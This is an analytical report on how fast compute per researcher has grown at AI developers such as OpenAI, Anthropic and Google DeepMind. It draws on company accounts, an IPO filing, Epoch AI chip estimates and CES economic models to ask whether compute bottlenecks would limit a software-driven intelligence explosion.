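# Compute per AI Researcher: How Fast It Has Risen and What It Shows

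## What compute per researcher measures

Compute per researcher is the computing power ("compute") that an AI company uses to develop its models, divided by the number of people who develop them. The ratio has risen at the companies that build the most capable systems, because their compute has grown faster than their staff. The best-documented case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. OpenAI's workforce only about doubled each year, according to figures that Jeffrey Heninger collected in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025).

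People who accept this still draw opposite conclusions. Some infer that compute can do part of what researchers do, since companies that could have hired more people bought more chips instead. Researchers' thinking and hardware would then be interchangeable to a degree, and a large supply of AI systems able to do research could speed up progress even if nobody added a chip. Others infer that each researcher now needs more compute to learn anything worth knowing, so extra researchers, human or artificial, would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

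Compute per researcher bears on the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems drive runaway progress by improving algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks a shortage of compute for experiments among the strongest objections to that scenario, but ultimately finds the objection unconvincing.

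### What the compute is for

Researchers first use compute for experiments. They train a model, usually much smaller than the one the company plans to sell, to test whether a new design, dataset or training method works. The final training run then produces the model the company releases. Generating answers with the finished model also takes compute, called inference compute, whether the user is a customer or an employee.

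R&D compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models. It covers experiments, the generation of training data, unreleased models, and final training runs. Experiment compute is R&D compute minus the final training runs of released models.

Companies' own accounts don't use these categories. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 finances listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, which OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years, which puts research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. It added this to training, for a total of $5 billion in R&D compute, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

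Training compute includes more than final training runs. Epoch AI counts a run as final only if it directly produced a released version, which excludes the "derisking" runs that prepare for it. By that definition, most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Estimating a researcher's compute from the size of published models alone would therefore miss most of it.

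Total compute is also a poor stand-in for R&D compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, but R&D had a larger share in 2024, so R&D compute must have grown more slowly than the total.

Inference for a company's internal use is hard to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that R&D costs at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, include internal use of Claude, and that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". When an employee has Claude write code or plan an experiment, the compute used is closer to labor than to experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count such work as labor. In their model, effective labor is the sum of human and AI research work, measured in the same units,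 and the AI part equals the number of AI researchers that the inference compute can run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also separates the two uses, and models only the compute that runs copies of an AI researcher. The distinction matters because "compute replaces labor" can mean either that chips run an artificial researcher or that more experiments make up for less thought. Data on compute per researcher from before AI systems did much research are evidence only about the second meaning.

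### Who counts as a researcher

Ideally, the denominator would be the number of people who design, run and interpret the experiments, including the engineers who keep the training code working, but outsiders can seldom count them. Whitfill and Wu took their headcounts from PitchBook, a market-data firm whose figures combine research and engineering staff with operations and product staff, so they had to assume that the mix stayed constant over time. Heninger also counted all employees. He found that press reports and market-research firms gave roughly the same headcounts for OpenAI until the end of 2023, then diverged until they differed by about a factor of two.

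In practice, compute per researcher often means compute per employee. If one source always counts twice as many people as another, the ratio is halved, but this doesn't change how fast it grows. A discrepancy that changes over time is worse because it also affects the growth rate. A change in the mix of staff has the same effect. If a company hires salespeople and support staff faster than scientists, its compute per employee will rise more slowly than its compute per researcher.

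### Dollars, computing power and experiments

Compute can be stated in three units. Dollar figures come straight from company accounts and can be compared directly with salaries, but they also include costs other than chips. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists fees to cloud providers, data-center rent, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's computing costs.

Computing power is a physical quantity, which researchers state in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs) or in H100-equivalents. The latter is the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI processor) that would match the total computing power of a mixed stock of chips. Epoch AI puts the usual rental price of an H100 at around $2 an hour, so a researcher with a compute budget of $1 million a year could keep about 57 of them running day and night. As chips improve, the same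 budget buys more computing power. Electric power is a rougher measure and can understate growth. OpenAI's capacity about tripled each year in gigawatts but quadrupled in H100-equivalents, because computing power per watt also rose.

The remaining unit is the frontier-scale experiment, which is as large as the current final training run or a fixed fraction of it. Whitfill and Wu divide experiment compute by the compute of the final run, then multiply by a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If researchers can rely on runs at a thousandth of full size, that factor is 1,000. Better algorithms do not raise the number of frontier-scale experiments, because they increase effective compute for experiments and for the final run by the same proportion.

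One rule covers growth in all three:

growth factor of the ratio = growth factor of compute ÷ growth factor of headcount

If a hypothetical company triples its compute budget and doubles its research staff in a year, its dollars per researcher grow by a factor of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much computing power, the company's total computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 1.4 = 4.2, or 2.1 per researcher. If the final training run grows fivefold in the same year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for frontier language models, and experiments keep a constant share of the budget, the company can run only 4.2 ÷ 5 = 0.84 times as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and 0.42 times as many per researcher.

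| Unit | Company total after one year | Per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 3x | 1.5x |
| Computing power | 4.2x | 2.1x |
| Frontier-scale experiments | 0.84x | 0.42x |

After three such years, each researcher would have about nine times the computing power but could run only 7% as many frontier-scale experiments. Whether these researchers are rich or poor in compute therefore depends on which measure is used.

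### Research as output from two inputs

To get from the ratio to a claim about what limits progress, one needs some account of how compute and labor combine. Whitfill and Wu use a standard tool from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is compute, L is labor, and F is the research effort they produce together, which determines how fast algorithms improve. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 2 and compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs uses about 2% more compute per researcher. If σ is 0.5, it uses about 0.5% more. Forethought writes the same function with ρ = (σ−1)/σ, so a negative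 ρ means that σ is below 1.

The size of σ also governs what happens when one input grows alone. Start with one unit of each input and equal weights, hold compute fixed, and multiply labor by ten:

- With σ near 0, research effort hardly moves. The two inputs work only in fixed proportions, as drivers and trucks do.
- With σ at 0.5, effort rises by a factor of 1.8, and no amount of further labor would take it past 2.
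- With σ equal to 1, it rises by 3.2. The formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas, and effort has no ceiling, though each tenfold increase in labor brings the same modest multiple.
- With σ at 2, it rises by 4.3, and labor can go on making up for the missing compute.

Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning that more of one can make up for having little of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning that it can't. Taken literally, a σ above 1 implies that a lab with no computers would still make some progress in machine learning, which is a reason to distrust the formula in conditions far from those anyone has observed. The formula also counts a brilliant researcher's labor the same as an average one's.

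The binding input is the one that would add most to progress if increased, while more of the other would add little. If the inputs are complements, one of them can be binding, and it could be either because the function is symmetric. This is a problem for the view that raw computing power and labor are strong complements. If they were, years of adding compute faster than people should have left labs with chips that their researchers could not put to good use, and people would now be the binding input.

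### Why the ratio might rise

Compute may be replacing labor. If σ is above 1, companies respond to cheaper compute by shifting their spending toward it, and they partly replace careful selection of experiments with broad searches over many.

The ratio may instead have risen because compute became cheaper. A fall in the price of compute raises the ratio at any σ above zero, even when the inputs are complements. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes a σ of exactly 1, and in its model the stock of compute still grows faster than the number of scientists. A rising ratio is therefore not evidence by itself that σ exceeds 1. Showing that requires knowing how much the ratio rose for a given fall in price or, equivalently, whether compute's share of spending grew.

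Experiments may also have gotten bigger. If researchers have to test their ideas at a scale that keeps pace with the final training run, they need more compute every year to run the same number of useful tests. Compute per researcher, measured in FLOP, then rises without letting researchers run more useful experiments.

The invented company shows how hard it is to tell substitutes from complements. Suppose that wages stay flat and the company minimizes its costs. Computing power became cheaper by a factor of 1.4 relative to a researcher's time, and the company responded by using 2.1 times as much of it per researcher. Use grew by more than the price fell, which fits a σ of about 2.2, so compute and labor look like substitutes. The result is different if we count frontier-scale experiments instead. Each one takes five times as much computing power as before, so its relative price rose by a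 factor of 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6, and the number per researcher fell to 0.42 times its earlier level. That drop is less than proportional to the price increase and fits a σ of about 0.7, so experiments and labor look like complements.

Both calculations describe the same purchases, in which the company spent 1.5 times as much on compute per researcher. If what it was buying became cheaper, the extra spending suggests that compute can replace people. If it became more expensive, the company was paying more for something it could not easily do without. Whitfill and Wu found the same reversal in data on four real companies.

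The right unit for compute per researcher depends on what researchers need the compute for, and especially on how much a small experiment can reveal about a large model. If small runs are good guides, the compute they use doesn't have to grow with the final training run, and FLOP is a sensible unit. If only runs near the frontier are informative, a researcher with twice the FLOP of a year ago may still be able to test fewer ideas, because those runs may have more than doubled in size.

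## Evidence from company accounts

Of these units, AI companies publish their own figures only in dollars. For years, outsiders saw the finances of the leading American developers only through leaks to reporters. In 2026, OpenAI's audited statements leaked, and Anthropic filed to go public. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), had already listed in Hong Kong that January.

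### OpenAI's research bill

The usual starting point for OpenAI is Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024. Both figures are for renting cloud computing, not building data centers, because OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI hardware that year. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion. The company was widely reported to have made a large loss, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, and spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a plausible margin of about 50% on sales. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, but this does not affect the R&D figure.

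In June 2026, the blogger Ed Zitron and the Financial Times published better figures from OpenAI's audited accounts. According to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on R&D in 2024, out of total costs of $12.48 billion. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, compute made up 64% of that R&D spending, and the other $2.8 billion paid for researchers, data and everything else. TechSpot reports that R&D spending rose to $19.18 billion in 2025, about 2.5 times the 2024 figure. Total costs rose slightly faster, to $34 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

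The published figures don't divide R&D spending between compute and pay, but they do allow a minimum and a maximum estimate for compute. Of the $19.18 billion spent on R&D, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider. That is more than half of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in total that year, according to Gizmodo. If the R&D payments bought compute, spending on R&D compute rose from $5 billion to at least $10.6 billion, a factor of 2.1. The true figure is higher if OpenAI also rented research compute from other suppliers. The maximum assumes that R&D spending on everything except compute stayed at $2.8 billion, which would leave $16.4 billion for compute, 3.3 times the 2024 figure.

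These accounts don't include headcount. If the workforce roughly doubled, as Heninger's figures suggest, R&D compute spending per employee rose by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. The top of that range is not believable, because it requires total pay to have stayed flat while the staff doubled. If other R&D spending doubled too, compute spending per employee rose by a factor of about 1.4. Even this may be too high. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg report in *OpenAI's First Half Results* that some of the company's largest expenses in the first half of 2025 were non-cash items, including stock payments to employees, so pay may well have grown faster than headcount.

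The 2024 base is also uncertain because it depends on Epoch AI's assumption that research compute is spread over two years. Without that assumption, the base falls to $4 billion and the minimum growth per employee rises from 1.1 to 1.3.

On any of these readings, OpenAI's compute budget per head grew modestly in 2025, while its total computing power roughly quadrupled. Much of the growth in computing power per employee therefore seems to have come from each dollar buying more, although the number of chips and annual compute spending do not necessarily grow at the same rate.

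### Anthropic's spending and headcount

Anthropic has itself published both parts of the ratio. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it offers shares to the public, dates from October 26, 2026, and the company amended it on November 2. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

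Those totals include the compute used to serve customers. To exclude it, Tom's Hardware subtracted the cost of serving paying customers ($1.02 billion, then $2.38 billion) and the most that free access to Claude could have cost ($119 million, then $640 million). That leaves at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion a year later for training, research and the company's internal use of Claude. These figures are minimums because the subtraction treats all serving costs as compute. The remainder grew 4.9-fold while total compute spending grew 3.8-fold, raising its share of the total from about 52% to 66%.

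Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Comparing 2026 spending with 2025 also requires a headcount for 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026. Dividing 5,300 by 2.7 gives about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

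Revenue per employee also implies that Anthropic had about 1,960 employees at the end of September 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that revenue per employee was $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 and $6.6 million in the following year. Revenue was $2.545 billion in the first nine months of 2025. It was about $0.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024, calculated from third-quarter 2026 revenue of $16.96 billion, which was 86 times as large. Dividing the total of $2.74 billion by $1.4 million gives about 1,960 people. For the later year, dividing revenue of about $35.3 billion by 5,300 employees gives just under $6.7 million each, close to the reported figure. Anthropic evidently uses its headcount at the end of the period, not an average.

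### Working out the ratio

The filing's figures allow the following arithmetic, though the ratios themselves are not Anthropic's:

- First half of 2025: $1.20 billion ÷ 1,960 employees = $0.61 million each
- First half of 2026: $5.93 billion ÷ 5,300 employees = $1.12 million each
- Growth: 1.12 ÷ 0.61 = 1.8

Spending on R&D compute and internal use rose by a factor of 4.9 while the number of employees rose by a factor of 2.7, so spending per employee rose by a factor of 1.8.

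The spending covers January to June, but the headcounts are from the end of September, by which time the company had hired many more people. One way to correct for this is to assume that the staff grew at a steady percentage rate between the known dates. Anthropic would then have had about 1,200 employees halfway through the first half of 2025 and about 3,200 halfway through the first half of 2026. Half-year spending per employee becomes $1.0 million and $1.8 million, much higher than before, but the growth factor is still 1.8. The factor barely changes because the workforce grew at nearly the same annual pace before September 2025 as after it, so using earlier headcounts raises both years' figures by a similar proportion.

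Later figures allow a comparison with exactly matching dates, but they count all compute, not just research compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses came to $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Financial Express reports a 329% increase over the same months of 2025, which implies about $4.38 billion for the earlier period. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* gives $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, up 382% from a year earlier. The table below converts everything to an annual rate.

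| Spending counted | Date of headcount | Per employee, 2025 | Per employee, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute and internal use, first half | End of September | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | 1.8x |
| R&D compute and internal use, first half | End of March (interpolated) | $2.0 million | $3.7 million | 1.8x |
| All compute, first nine months | End of September | $3.0 million | $4.7 million | 1.6x |
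| All compute, third quarter | End of September | $4.2 million | $7.4 million | 1.8x |

Growth is between 1.6 and 1.8 in every row. The second row gives the best estimate of research compute, $3.7 million a year per employee in early 2026. At the usual price of $2 an hour, that would rent about 210 H100s around the clock for each employee, including non-research staff such as lawyers and salespeople.

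However, the amount of computing a dollar bought changed over this period. About $5 billion of the bill for the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term capacity, which cost Anthropic significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company has not published the price difference. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, and Anthropic had bought none a year earlier, the third-quarter bill would be about $7.4 billion at contract prices, and spending per employee would have grown by a factor of 1.3 rather than 1.8. Better chips have the opposite effect, because they provide more computing power per dollar. Spending figures alone are not enough to tell which effect was larger.

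### Who chose the ratio, and when

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and describes its compute base as one that "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". Much of the compute its researchers used in early 2026 therefore came from decisions the company made in late 2024 or 2025, when it employed far fewer people and expected far less revenue. Hiring responds much faster, so Anthropic's mix of compute and staff poorly fits economists' view of a firm's inputs as a choice it makes at current prices.

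Supply also limits how much compute companies can buy. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Such a company has less compute per researcher than it would choose at the current price. If the restriction later eases, the ratio will jump even though compute replaces people no better than before.

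Anthropic's contracts also suggest that its compute spending per employee will keep rising for at least another year. CNN Chile reports purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Compute and infrastructure expenses in the previous twelve months were about $21.7 billion, an estimate that combines the nine-month figures for both years with the $7.3 billion Asianet Newsable gives for all of 2025. The commitments falling due are 3.2 times those expenses, before any further short-term purchases. To keep compute spending per employee from rising, Anthropic would need about 17,000 staff by September 2027. It would have to add about 11,700 people in a year, after taking five years to reach its current 5,300. Payments may not be recorded as expenses in the year they fall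 due, and suppliers may deliver late, but the gap is probably wide enough for the ratio to rise anyway.

### Compute compared with pay

The accounts can also be used to compare a company's spending on compute with its spending on people. Epoch AI has done this for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their prospectuses. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used earlier reporting by The Information, which did not separate staff from other costs. The last row of the table compares Epoch AI's compute estimate for OpenAI with the total in the audited accounts.

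| Company and period | Total costs | R&D compute | Inference compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% with other costs | – |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $12.5 billion | 40% | 14% | 46% with other costs | – |

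R&D compute is by far the largest expense at MiniMax and Z.ai. In nine months, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff, or $3.0 on compute for every dollar of pay. In six months, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff, a ratio of 2.5. These staff costs include stock-based pay and cover all employees, so R&D compute spending per dollar of research pay must be higher.

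Multiplying such a figure by average pay gives compute per employee. If MiniMax paid its staff an illustrative average of $100,000 a year, each employee would have about $300,000 of R&D compute. Companies with similar budgets can differ widely in compute per employee because a lab that pays half as much can keep the same split between chips and salaries while employing twice as many people, each with half the compute. Shares of spending are therefore a poor guide to how much compute a researcher in Beijing has compared with one in San Francisco.

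Anthropic's row was a projection, and the company's filing shows that it was close on compute but far too low on other costs, including staff. Using The Information's reporting, Epoch AI put training at $4.1 billion and derived $2.7 billion for inference from a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, for a compute total of $6.8 billion. The filing's figure for 2025 is $7.3 billion. Epoch AI estimated total costs of $9.7 billion by adding $5.2 billion of projected losses to revenue. Daily Sabah reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which implies costs of about $12.7 billion. Compute was therefore 58% of the total rather than 70%, and everything else came to $5.4 billion rather than $2.9 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the projected loss was a figure for EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a measure from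 which companies often also exclude stock pay.

If compute is replacing labor, its share of research spending should rise as it gets cheaper relative to pay. Anthropic's accounts don't settle whether that share has risen. Compute was 56% of operating expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 55% in the same months of 2026, which would imply a σ of about 1 if research spending followed the same pattern. But operating expenses also include $2.1 billion for a donation program, as well as sales and marketing, which rose sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 and covers the cut that partners take for reselling Claude. None of this is research labor, and it could easily hide a rise in compute's share of the research budget.

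OpenAI's R&D spending is closer to what the test requires, because it excludes sales and administration. Compute made up about 64% of it in 2024. In 2025 the share was between 55% (if only the payments to Microsoft were compute) and 85% (if nothing else in the R&D budget grew). The share may have fallen or risen, so OpenAI's audited accounts are compatible with a σ above or below 1.

### Costs in the wrong column

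The division between research compute and other compute depends partly on accounting choices. The same chip can run an experiment at night and serve customers in the morning, and Anthropic does not disclose how it allocates its shared pool of chips among training, research and serving customers in its accounts. Tom's Hardware calculates R&D compute by subtracting the uses that can be priced from the total, so overestimating the cost of serving customers leads to an underestimate of R&D compute, and vice versa.

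Staff use of Claude is a growing part of that remainder. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that the value of this use at customer prices first exceeded monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock pay, in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Staff use Claude for research and coding, but also for sales and operations. If we follow Whitfill and Wu, the research part counts as labor and should be subtracted from the compute side of the ratio.

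Internal use was too small to affect the 1.8-fold growth up to the first half of 2026, but it might affect the same calculation for 2027. List prices far exceed Anthropic's costs. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. A 250-fold rise over eight months, if it was steady, means that use doubled every month. If Anthropic's 3,400 or so employees in April cost $400,000 a year each in cash, or about $110 million a month in total, internal use would have cost around $130 million in the first half of 2026, barely 2% of the $5.93 billion. In the third quarter it would have cost about $900 million, or 9% of all compute. These costs understate what the company gave up, because customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had and it could have sold them many of the hours that its own staff used.

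Anthropic's accounts up to June 30, 2026 understate the cost of its staff because they leave out some stock pay, which distorts the comparison with compute. The company has promised employees restricted stock units, which are shares they receive later if they meet certain conditions. IBTimes UK reports that on June 30 Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of expense from these units to record, over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion a year, nearly as much as the $12 billion a year it was spending on R&D compute and internal use in the first half. If the company had listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion of this expense at once for work its employees had already done.

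The omission does not affect compute per employee, because headcount is the same however a company pays its staff. It does affect estimates of σ, which compare the change in compute per employee with the change in relative prices. If researchers' pay rose faster than the accounts show, the price of compute relative to labor also fell by more than they show, so a σ calculated from recorded pay would be too high.

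Finally, these figures are averages over all of a company's employees, not only its researchers. This matters a good deal for Anthropic, because its revenue grew about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026 and it presumably needed many more people to sell and support its products. If researchers and engineers fell from 60% of the staff in early 2025 to 40% a year later, their number would have grown by a factor of 1.8 while total staff grew by a factor of 2.7. R&D compute would then have grown by a factor of 2.7 per researcher, compared with 1.8 per employee. The estimated $3.7 million of compute per employee in early 2026 would amount to over $9 million a year per researcher. A shift toward research staff would instead mean that compute per researcher grew more slowly than compute per employee, but such a shift is hard to reconcile with how fast the business grew. The figure of 1.8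 is therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate the growth in compute per researcher, measured in dollars.

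## Evidence from outside counts of chips and staff

Measuring the ratio in computing power instead of dollars requires a count of chips, which labs seldom publish. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimates, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at the end of 2024 and 2025.

Epoch AI counts the chips a lab can use, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, because they also need them to serve cloud customers or to choose which ads and posts people see. Epoch counts idle and busy chips equally, since outsiders can't observe how heavily a lab uses its chips.

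Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Real workloads run below peak speed, so two fleets with the same rating can deliver different amounts of useful work.

### From electricity to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To turn power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that what OpenAI added each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to six months for installation. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000, Epoch would assign 60 of every 100 megawatts OpenAI added that year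 to H100s and 40 to A100s.

This method gives 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023, 386,000 for 2024 and 1.74 million for 2025. The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt rose from about 515 to about 920 over that period.

The biggest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only the computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks is 90% likely. If they also include cooling and other overheads, the true number of chips is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. That error would affect every year alike, so it would barely change the growth rate.

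Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chips from its reported cloud spending and rental prices. For the end of 2025, this method gave 1.64 million, almost the same as the power method, but for the end of 2024 it gave 506,000, about a third higher than the estimate based on power. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025 according to the power method and 3.2 according to the spending method. Epoch AI prefers the power method because it needs fewer assumptions, but OpenAI rounded its 0.6 gigawatt figure to one decimal place, and the rounding alone could move the growth rate by 8% in either direction.

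The 2025 estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 980 for Anthropic's other chips. The resulting estimate is 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

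Two checks on this number give different results. Two Amazon campuses probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips alone, which makes a total above a million plausible. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. At OpenAI's prices, that would have paid for about 690,000 H100-equivalents, which is within the range for the two campuses alone. Cheaper chips or a surge in capacity late in the year could explain the difference.

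No power figure exists for Anthropic in 2024, so Epoch AI divided its annualized year-end spending of $3.6 billion by $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, which gives 209,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate of Anthropic's growth in 2025 is less reliable than OpenAI's because it is calculated from a spending-based figure for 2024 and a power-based figure for 2025.

### Labs inside larger companies

It is hard to find out what share of Google's chips Google DeepMind gets. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were operating. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. This gives a total of 46% of the operating chips, or 1.58 million. Google gave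 no such breakdown for 2024, and Epoch AI calls its assumption of about 44% for that year "a fairly unprincipled guess".

Meta poses the same problem. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and many of them ran the systems that recommend posts and ads. Industry analysts estimate that the chips were split roughly evenly between recommendations and frontier AI. Epoch AI assigns 52% to the AI lab, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds a small amount for rented chips.

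SpaceXAI's chips are the easiest to count because most of them are in two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2, and SpaceX has published specific figures about these sites. The main uncertainty is whether part of an expansion at Colossus 2 was already running at the end of 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
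|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124–480) | 996 (606–1,638) | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171–237) | 635 (587–787) | 3.1x |

The ranges come from simulations that draw each uncertain input many times, so they are only as reliable as the ranges Epoch AI chose for those inputs. Epoch AI based the input ranges for OpenAI and SpaceXAI largely on company disclosures, but those for DeepMind and Meta on judgments about internal politics and priorities. The growth rates for DeepMind and Meta could easily be wrong by half.

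### Two ways to count staff

Headcount estimates differ between sources. Heninger, relying mostly on market-research firms, estimated that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had about 7,400 employees, Anthropic 2,300 and DeepMind 6,700, with long-run growth of 2.0x, 2.4x and 1.4x a year respectively. Epoch AI's counts are lower, and Heninger calculated that they imply growth of 1.7x a year at OpenAI and 3x at Anthropic.

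Epoch AI's *AI companies*, the database behind the lower counts, relies on company statements and press reports and aims to count full-time permanent staff. Market-research firms such as PitchBook and RocketReach don't fully explain their methods, which can include surveys and data from LinkedIn. Former employees and contractors may still list a company on their profiles, which would raise these firms' counts. Press reports can make counts too low because, as Epoch AI notes, a headcount in the news may be months old. If a company's staff doubles every year, a six-month-old count is about 30% too low.

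Anthropic's filing can be used to check both the market-research and the press-based headcounts at one company. It implies about 1,960 employees at the end of September 2025, so the market-research figure of 2,300 was about 17% too high. Heninger also projected Epoch AI's press-based counts forward, to 14,000 employees in 2027. If that projection is for July, as his others are, working backward at 3x a year gives about 2,050 employees for September 2025 and 900 for the end of 2024, when the true number was about 940. Both results are within about 5% of the true number.

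That is a reason to trust the lower counts for OpenAI too, although one company is a small sample. Heninger also mentions that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, cautioned against the higher numbers, which is another reason to trust the lower ones.

The filing's count for September 2026 is still the newest. It implies that Anthropic's staff grew by a factor of 2.7 a year from the end of 2024, a rate between the two earlier estimates. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. When Epoch AI calculated revenue per employee in May 2026, it had to assume that OpenAI had kept hiring at the average pace of the previous six months.

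DeepMind's headcount leaves out many people who do legal, sales or support work for its products, because other parts of Google employ them. Their counterparts at OpenAI count as OpenAI staff. Compute per employee at DeepMind therefore looks higher than it would at an independent company with the same projects. In addition, half of Heninger's data points for DeepMind come from a single source.

### H100-equivalents per employee

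The table below divides the chip estimates by year-end headcounts. Anthropic's headcount for the end of 2025, about 2,500, assumes steady growth between the dates its filing covers. The other headcounts come from applying the growth rates above to the nearest available figure for each company. Meta and SpaceXAI are missing because Heninger found too few counts to estimate a trend for either.

| Lab and source of headcount | Staff, end of 2024 and 2025 | Per employee, 2024 | Per employee, 2025 | Low growth | Middle | High growth |
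|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, press reports | 2,000; 3,300 | 200 | 520 | 1.9x | 2.7x | 3.3x |
| OpenAI, market research | 4,400; 8,800 | 90 | 200 | 1.6x | 2.3x | 2.8x |
| Anthropic, filing | 940; 2,500 | 220 | 470 | 1.5x | 2.1x | 3.1x |
| Google DeepMind, mixed sources | 5,200; 7,300 | 80 | 220 | 1.7x | 2.7x | 4.3x |

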